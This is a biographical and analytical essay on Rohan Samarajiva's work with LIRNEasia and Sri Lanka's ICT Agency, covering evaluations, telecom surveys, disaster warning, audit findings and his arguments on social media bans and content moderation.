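IDRC commissioned Zenda Ofir to study five cases in which LIRNEasia had tried to influence policy. She found clear and direct effects in two, the Sri Lankan tax and the Indonesian prices. In the other three, LIRNEasia was one of many influential voices, and its effect was hard to separate from theirs.

An outside panel then reviewed the whole IDRC programme that had funded LIRNEasia. *Pan Asia Networking External Panel Review* (Kolko, Unwin and Zinnbauer, 2010) confirmed both successes, but advised IDRC not to judge its other projects by them. Many of the panel's informants thought LIRNEasia was a special case because so many of its people worked almost entirely on policy, and because of "the strong personality at the center of the group". The panel did not name this person, but almost certainly meant Samarajiva, who was then chief executive.

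A colleague of his replied in a comment on a post by LIRNEasia (2010). She suggested that IDRC treat the panel's reasons as a recipe. IDRC could invite proposals from groups with a credible leader, a dedicated team and a field where policy could change, and see whether the results could be repeated. She added that LIRNEasia could help run the experiment.

The panel held more than 40 interviews, mostly by telephone, but acknowledged that it got only six replies to an online survey and visited no projects in Asia. It also wished it had spoken to more people with no connection to the programme. It relied partly on Ofir's study to confirm the two cases, so the two evaluations are not fully independent of each other.

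### Telephones in poor households

LIRNEasia's best-known research is a series of surveys of telephone use among the poorest groups, known as the "bottom of the pyramid". One round covered India, Pakistan, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Thailand. IDRC's review reports that 20 to 50 per cent of these people owned a phone, but about 90 per cent could use one, by borrowing or sharing one or using a public phone.

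They were also careful with money. Many called only at off-peak hours or kept a mobile just for incoming calls. Others rang and hung up before anyone answered, to send a signal for free. Some carried several SIM cards to call each network at its own cheaper rate. Because the poorest users cared more about price, LIRNEasia advised governments to license more competitors before working on number portability, which lets customers keep their number when they change company.

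A figure of 90 per cent for access hides important differences, since people who borrow a phone depend on its owner's goodwill. Samarajiva had raised a similar problem in his work on caller ID. With Ayesha Zainudeen and Tahani Iqbal, he examined gender in "Who's got the phone?", a 2010 article in *New Media and Society*. IDRC's review describes a separate survey in rural Pakistan in which more than 40 per cent of the women needed permission from a husband, father or brother to use communication technology, although they might well be counted as having access.

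LIRNEasia concluded from the surveys that poor people would reach the internet through mobile phones rather than shared computers. In 2009, writing in a magazine for people who ran village computer centres, Samarajiva argued that PCs were not the best way to bring such services to rural areas. IDRC was also supporting a campaign for computer centres in India's villages, to which the Indian government had committed about $20 million in 2005.

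He and Zainudeen edited *ICT Infrastructure in Emerging Asia* (2008), which reports findings from the surveys. Its subtitle, *Policy and Regulatory Roadblocks*, echoes his 2004 speeches. *Information Lives of the Poor* (2013), which he wrote with Elder, Gillwald and Galperin, appeared in English, French, Spanish and Burmese.

### Disaster warning

The Indian Ocean tsunami struck in December 2004, less than four months after LIRNEasia opened. People in its path received no official warning. Samarajiva had argued in a 2001 article that telecommunications regulators should make disaster preparedness a priority. On 17 March 2005, he and three co-authors published a plan for a Sri Lankan warning system for every kind of hazard. A paper on dam failures followed in 2006.

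LIRNEasia ran a trial to find out how best to get early warnings to local communities, since a warning that reaches only an office in the capital is of little use. The trial compared five technologies, according to LIRNEasia's *IDRC Archives*: satellite radios that could receive alerts addressed to them, remote alarms, mobile phones, fixed phones and small satellite dishes. IDRC counts the Sri Lankan government's adoption of LIRNEasia's approach to early warning among the results of its programme.

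In September 2007, Sri Lanka issued a tsunami warning and evacuated people after an earthquake off Sumatra. LIRNEasia concluded that a complete lack of warning, as in 2004, was now unlikely. But Samarajiva and N. Gunawardene argued in a 2013 article on "crying wolf" that false alarms also do harm, because people who have evacuated unnecessarily may stay at home the next time.

### Mobile-phone records and Colombo's traffic

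From about 2012, LIRNEasia worked with mobile companies' call records, which Samarajiva wanted to put to public use. In the 1990s he had studied transaction-generated information, which includes such records, as a threat to privacy.

A call record shows which mast handled a call and when. Once a company has replaced its customers' numbers with codes, researchers can see where a phone usually is at night and during working hours. Combining the records of many phones shows how people move around a city. A census can provide some of this information, but it is expensive and soon out of date. Samarajiva co-wrote articles in 2015 and 2016 on using such records to plan Colombo's transport and land use, and another in 2017 on how people's movements spread dengue.

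Even with names removed, a phone that spends every night in one street and every day in one office may be easy to link to its owner. In 2014 Samarajiva drafted guidelines for outsiders who use mobile companies' data. Privacy has become a more pressing concern since then. Galpaya and colleagues describe newer work on whether digital records could help identify poor households for welfare payments. A traffic planner needs only totals, but this use means drawing conclusions about particular families. Galpaya's team calls the idea a radical change that needs testing before any government adopts it.

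### Training younger researchers

CPRsouth, or Communication Policy Research south, was a series of conferences for researchers from Asia and, later, Africa, with tutorials for younger scholars. Samarajiva joined its board in 2007, chaired it from 2016 to 2020 and taught at the tutorials in Taipei, Zanzibar, Yangon and Maputo. He and Sujata Gamage wrote a history of the project covering 2006 to 2018. In 2017, while he was chair, he and Gayani Hurulle won the CPRsouth award for best policy brief.

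In its final report to IDRC on its 2008-10 work, LIRNEasia (2010) said that reviewers had found the papers better each year. It also surveyed participants to see whether they went on to publish or win grants. But the response rate fell from 41 per cent in 2008 to about 26 per cent in 2012, according to slides from LIRNEasia (2013). People with something to report are more likely to answer, so these surveys cannot show how the typical participant fared.

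### Donors, companies and politics

IDRC has been involved in nearly everything described here. It paid for the launch event in 2004 and much of the research, published or co-published both books, and commissioned the evaluations. It had its own reasons to want evidence that its grants had changed policy. Britain's Department for International Development was the other main funder in 2010. More than a decade later, LIRNEasia still depended on IDRC for important work, including a 2021 national survey on the effects of the pandemic and all its efforts to publicise its findings on Covid-19 and the economic crisis that followed.

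There is little sign that donors dictated LIRNEasia's conclusions. Its own outlook is a more likely source of bias, since Galpaya and colleagues describe LIRNEasia as "pro-poor, pro-market". Lower taxes on mobile phones and lighter price regulation suit mobile companies, and LIRNEasia showed company executives its survey results early so that they could design cheaper services. But its Indonesian study cost the large operators money, and its broadband tests led some providers to change misleading advertisements.

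Two of LIRNEasia's leading figures also took part in party politics. De Silva, who was its lead economist and had campaigned with Samarajiva against the mobile tax, later entered Parliament for the main opposition alliance. LIRNEasia congratulated him in *Parliament of Sri Lanka Archives* and noted that he had done much of his policy advocacy outside his work there. In 2011, while still chief executive, Samarajiva was policy coordinator and spokesperson for a mayoral candidate. These political ties made it harder for LIRNEasia to be the body that all parties trusted, as he had hoped in 2004, though they don't make its research wrong.

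## What public offices has he held since, and what does he argue on digital policy?

Samarajiva returned to government in 2002 as a team leader at the Ministry for Economic Reform, Science and Technology. He was responsible for infrastructure reforms and stayed until 2004, according to the ICT Agency's online biography, *Prof Rohan Samarajiva* (2018). The minister was Milinda Moragoda, whose campaign for mayor of Colombo Samarajiva joined in 2011.

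### International calls and e-Sri Lanka

The incumbent's protection on international calls expired in August 2002, while Samarajiva was at the ministry. The agreement with NTT had fixed that date, so the reformers of 2002 did not choose it, but they had to deal with the consequences. Samarajiva later published an article on the telecommunications reforms of 2002-03. His official biography credits him with infrastructure reforms in general, without singling out international calls.

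Samarajiva reportedly helped to design e-Sri Lanka, a US$83 million digital development programme. He and R. Singh wrote a chapter about it for a 2006 World Bank book, covering regulatory reform and "smart subsidies", limited payments to get companies to serve places they would otherwise avoid. Samarajiva had tried something similar with rural payphones in 1999.

The ICT Agency began carrying out e-Sri Lanka in 2003, and Samarajiva was on its first board until 2005. At the World Bank's request, the cabinet let the agency run its own finances and administration, and the agency hired staff on one-year contracts outside the usual public-sector rules. This avoided a problem he had described in the 1991 telephone regulator, which could not afford qualified staff.

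The programme put birth, marriage and death certificates online, connected government offices to a shared network and promoted Sri Lanka to foreign companies as a place to send office work. APNIC's *LKSeries* (2016), an article from the Asia-Pacific registry of internet addresses, also credits the agency with more than 1,000 rural computer centres (Nenasalas). In 2007 Samarajiva, Helani Galpaya and Shamistra Soysa won a conference prize for "Dial-a-gov?", a paper on offering government services by telephone instead.

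### Chairman of the ICT Agency

In April 2018 he returned to the agency as chairman. A month earlier he had attacked the government's ban on social media in a *New York Times* article that quoted the telecommunications minister defending it. The agency came under that minister's ministry, so the government evidently did not hold the article against him. He already had ties to the government. He had just served on President Maithripala Sirisena's committee on a "2030 vision" for the country, and in 2016 he had written an essay called "Erosion of rule of law ending" for an official volume on the president's first year.

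Some readers who commented on the news in the Daily Mirror (2018) objected to his support for a proposed economic agreement with India, and one predicted that the agreement would send information technology work there. In LIRNEasia's *Rohan Samarajiva appointed Chair of ICTA* (2018), a colleague praised him for believing that governments should not do what markets and civil society can do.

The new board said that within a week it had started reviewing the agency's work. It wanted to concentrate on fewer projects and restore momentum. Samarajiva hoped the agency would "again become a trusted partner", which implies that it had lost people's trust. The board had inherited a long list of projects, including a programme described by ICTA (2020) that had promised 1,000 "smart" classrooms by 2018.

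### What the agency delivered

By the end of 2018 the agency had connected 847 of a planned 860 government sites to a new version of the shared network. Sri Lanka Telecom, which Samarajiva had once regulated, supplied the service. A government cloud, which lets departments use shared servers instead of buying their own, went live in August, about seven months late. Vehicle owners in every province could now renew their revenue licences online. These results come from the Ministry of Digital Infrastructure and Information Technology's *Performance Report*, which also lists 319 new websites for district and divisional offices.

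Most of this work had started before April 2018, so the new board mainly finished it. Other projects were delayed. A system for managing welfare payments was 79 per cent complete, but in December it still had no cloud space. A system for the Employees' Trust Fund, begun in 2016, did not complete user tests until September 2021. ICTA (2023) blamed the delays up to 2019 mainly on the agency's own budget problems.

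A constitutional crisis also interfered. It began in October 2018, when President Sirisena dismissed the prime minister. The ministry's own history has a gap from 26 October to 28 December, when the government re-established it under a new name.

### Money and controls

The most serious criticism came in the National Audit Office of Sri Lanka's *Information and Communication Technology Agency of Sri Lanka (Pvt) Ltd*, in which the Auditor General gave no opinion on the 2018 accounts because he could not get enough evidence. For example, the agency could not show how it had valued its equipment. It recorded one group of debts at Rs 42 million, while the creditors confirmed Rs 77 million.

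At the end of 2018 the agency owed Rs 1.53 billion more than it owned, about US$8 million at the time. The auditors doubted that it could keep operating. It had spent Rs 32 million of Gates Foundation money, meant for three projects, on its running costs. It had also failed to carry out 26 projects in that year's procurement plan, worth about Rs 3.06 billion.

In late 2020, the agency's management blamed the Finance Ministry for years of inadequate funding. Samarajiva had left about a year earlier, so management had little reason to protect him. The accounts mostly support its explanation. The agency made a surplus of Rs 330 million in 2018, when its grants rose sharply, and a deficit of Rs 366 million in 2019, when they fell. The 2018 surplus implies a shortfall of about Rs 1.86 billion before he arrived, close to the Rs 1.89 billion shortfall at the end of 2019. The Treasury covered most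 of that shortfall in 2020.

The agency may also have abandoned some of the work deliberately. The auditors complained that 37 unfinished projects from 2017 were missing from the 2018 plan and that it had abandoned 11 of them. But the board had set out to concentrate on fewer projects, and management said some of the 37 were low priorities or had gone to other bodies.

Lack of money is a poor excuse for the agency's weak bookkeeping. It sent the auditors its accounts for 2016 and 2017 in January 2020 and those for 2018 in September 2020, so the auditors received none of them while he was chairman. The agency had no chief financial officer from October 2018 to June 2019.

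The next audit, the National Audit Office of Sri Lanka's *Information and Communication Technology Agency of Sri Lanka (Private) Limited*, accepted the 2019 accounts with reservations. It found payment vouchers worth Rs 526 million that the chief executive had not approved, and no formal arrangement for anyone else to approve them. Samarajiva was both chairman and acting chief executive from July to October 2019. The audit does not name anyone or say in which months the payments were made. It describes a failure of control and does not find that anyone misused the money, but a board is responsible for ensuring that such controls exist.

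### A draft digital policy

While chairing both the agency and LIRNEasia, Samarajiva also directed the drafting of *National Digital Policy for Sri Lanka 2020-2025* (2019). LIRNEasia's Tahani Iqbal wrote the draft with help from her colleague Gayani Hurulle. The government gained the help of researchers who knew the subject, but LIRNEasia became a co-author of a policy that it might otherwise have assessed from outside.

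LIRNEasia's chief executive, Helani Galpaya, still criticised the government, complaining at a public discussion the organisation held that officials produced policy documents piecemeal, whether or not anyone needed them. Samarajiva agreed that the country had no overall framework, but said the minister was backing the new draft, according to the Daily Mirror's *Need for overarching digital policy framework urged to avoid confusion*. The ministry's list of projects suggests Galpaya was right. In 2018 the ministry was paying separately for a digital strategy, an e-government policy and a policy on map data.

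The draft is dated 7 October 2019. Gotabaya Rajapaksa won the presidential election the following month, and the ministers who had supported the policy lost office.

### How his term ended

On 19 December 2019 Jayantha De Silva, who ran the Sri Lankan arm of the software company IFS, became chairman of the agency. The Morning's *IFS Sri Lanka's Jayantha De Silva new ICTA Chairman* (2019) reported that he was replacing Samarajiva, but not whether Samarajiva had resigned or the government had removed him. Daily FT's *President appoints tech-studded ICTA board to drive digital Sri Lanka* (2019) reported that Rajapaksa had named a whole new board. Samarajiva's departure was therefore part of a wider change to the board a month after the election, and is little evidence of what the new president thought of him.

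In January 2020 the president moved the agency to the Ministry of Defence. ICTA reported that the ministry's secretary, Kamal Gunaratne, told staff the move would help the government digitalise more efficiently.

### Committees since 2022

Samarajiva's more recent public work has been on committees listed in his CV on LIRNEasia's website. In 2023-24 he sat on the special committee for selling the state's stake in Sri Lanka Telecom. He had warned in 2000 that such sales put pressure on the regulator. In 2023 he also chaired a committee on defining and measuring digital literacy, and served on a review of public spending on education.

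In 2025 he chaired an ICT Agency committee on how the government should contract for digital projects. Earlier problems at the agency show why this needed attention. While he chaired the agency, it was paying a company to build a computer system for the Government Analyst's Department, which does forensic work. A consultant had written the system's requirements and the department had signed them, but it later found that major functions were missing. By the end of 2019 the agency had paid Rs 17.5 million of a Rs 23.4 million contract, and the project was on hold.

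The cabinet decided on 27 January 2025 to liquidate the agency, according to Daily FT's *GovTech to take over ICTA role* (2025). By April 2026 the government was preparing to hand the agency's projects to a new state company, GovTech, and policy to a separate Digital Economy Authority. Experts quoted in Sirimanna's *ICTA exit turning point in digital transformation* said it had never been clear whether the agency was supposed to make policy or carry out projects. Under Samarajiva it had done both. GovTech was also to take over the government network, which by then reached more than 850 institutions, about as many as in 2018.

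Since 2025 he has also served on an expert committee that advises the Ministry of Digital Economy on SLUDI, the country's digital identity project. His January 2026 CV lists this as a current post, along with seats on the National Archives advisory council and at the registry for Sri Lankan internet addresses.

### Columns and a book in Sinhala

Most Sri Lankans who know of Samarajiva probably know him from the press. He wrote for the Sinhala weekly *Ravaya* from 2006 to 2018, then moved to *Anidda*, another Sinhala paper. In 2012, *Ravaya*'s publishing house published an economics book he wrote with C. J. Amaratunge. He translates its Sinhala title as *Economic strategies appropriate for us*. While running the telecommunications regulator in 1998-99, he also presented a weekly item on technology and world affairs on a Saturday morning television programme.

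He wrote an English-language column, "Choices," for Lanka Business Online from 2005 to 2015. It was one of three finalists for the 2009 Bastiat Prize for online journalism. He has written for the *Financial Times* of Colombo since 2014 and the *Daily Mirror* since 2025.

### Banning social media

In March 2018 mobs attacked Muslims and their shops and mosques in the Kandy district, after a Sinhalese Buddhist truck driver was killed in a road-rage incident. The government blocked Facebook, WhatsApp and other services across the country for about a week. It gave the order through Samarajiva's former agency, the Telecommunications Regulatory Commission, which operates under the president's authority, according to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2018*.

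Samarajiva responded with *Banning Social Media Won’t Stop Hate Speech* (2018). He compared the ban to a curfew, the colonial method of stopping mobs by keeping people off the streets. The government had no legal power over Facebook, so it used its power over telephone companies. Only about 30 per cent of the population used the internet or Facebook, and he thought people could just as easily have organised the violence by telephone or over a neighbour's fence. Television and radio reached far more people, and hate speech against minorities had been part of Sri Lankan politics for decades.

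He also drew on LIRNEasia's research in Myanmar. People there usually first saw false stories in a Facebook or WhatsApp group, where the stories seemed to come from a friend or relative. Since many people belonged to several groups, a story could spread from one to another and look trustworthy each time. Samarajiva concluded that the people passing stories on mattered as much as the platform. He wanted Facebook to find and remove hate speech before anyone complained, and he wanted the government to work with all the media long before violence broke out.

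Officials saw blocking Facebook as a last resort, according to BuzzFeed News' *We Had To Stop Facebook*, after the company had ignored years of requests from the government and civil society groups to act against accounts that incited violence. This weakens Samarajiva's advice to act earlier, because people had already tried to. He was right that Facebook's officials offered nothing specific in return for lifting the ban, but the ban did get their attention. By his own account, it brought them to Sri Lanka to ask the president to lift it.

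His Myanmar findings do not clearly count against a ban, either. If rumours spread because they come from trusted people in online groups, closing the groups for a few days could slow the rumours at the most dangerous moment. It is hard to know whether the ban did so in Kandy, since nobody can say how the week would have gone with Facebook available. Samarajiva's case is stronger on the longer term, because a week without Facebook does nothing about the fear and distrust that make people willing to join a mob.

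The argument resumed after the Easter bombings of April 2019, when the government blocked social media again. The American technology journalist Kara Swisher welcomed the decision in *Sri Lanka Shut Down Social Media. My First Thought Was ‘Good.’* (2019). She thought it could save lives, because the companies seemed unable to control what they had built.

### Punishing speech or removing it

Samarajiva returned to the subject that year in *‘Doing something’ about social media?*, published in The Daily Star while he was chairman of the ICT Agency. Mobs had again attacked Muslims on 13 May, three weeks after the bombings. He gave social media more weight than he had in 2018, and wrote that platforms were better than newspapers or television at spreading material based on fear, because their income depends on holding people's attention and danger attracts it.

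He was sceptical of new criminal penalties but argued that incitement to violence should be a crime in any medium. He wanted courts to decide cases quickly and publicise the punishments, since long prison sentences deter nobody if the state never enforces them.

But he thought criminal law was unsuited to stopping a riot. In any country with the rule of law, the state must bring a charge, the accused must have a chance to answer it and an unbiased authority must decide. That takes at least weeks, while a riot may last only hours. So he wanted the platforms to remove dangerous posts themselves, under their own terms of service, with governments and civil society groups helping to shape the standards. He recommended the Christchurch Call, an agreement of this kind, led by France and New Zealand, between governments and technology companies.

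This is quicker because it skips the hearing, but without one, a person whose post a company removes by mistake gets none of the protections that Samarajiva wanted from the state. The plan also depends on companies that had already let Sri Lanka down. He had written in 2018 that Facebook had limited ability to answer complaints about Sinhala posts quickly and consistently, and he does not explain in his 2019 column what a government should do if a platform fails to act. In 2022-23 he served on an advisory group for a code of practice for social media companies.

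### Personal data and artificial intelligence

From 2015 to 2019 Samarajiva was on the privacy advisory group of Global Pulse, a United Nations initiative that uses large data sets for development and relief work. By then he doubted the value of customers' consent and had drafted his guidelines on mobile-phone data. Rules for those who use the data allow useful research that would be impossible if millions of people had to sign consent forms. But they give the people in the records no way to refuse, and a national identity system makes that problem harder because few people can avoid dealing with the state.

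In 2019 the UN group became an advisory group on the governance of data and artificial intelligence, and according to his CV, he served until 2023. He has published little on AI. The 2018 article on social media mentions it in one line, where media companies are urged to use both AI and "plain old elbow grease" against hate speech. In 2020 he contributed a short story, "The goddess", to a University of Washington collection about AI in different cultures. He had earlier written a chapter, which he called "a social science fiction", for a 2013 book on South Asia in 2060.
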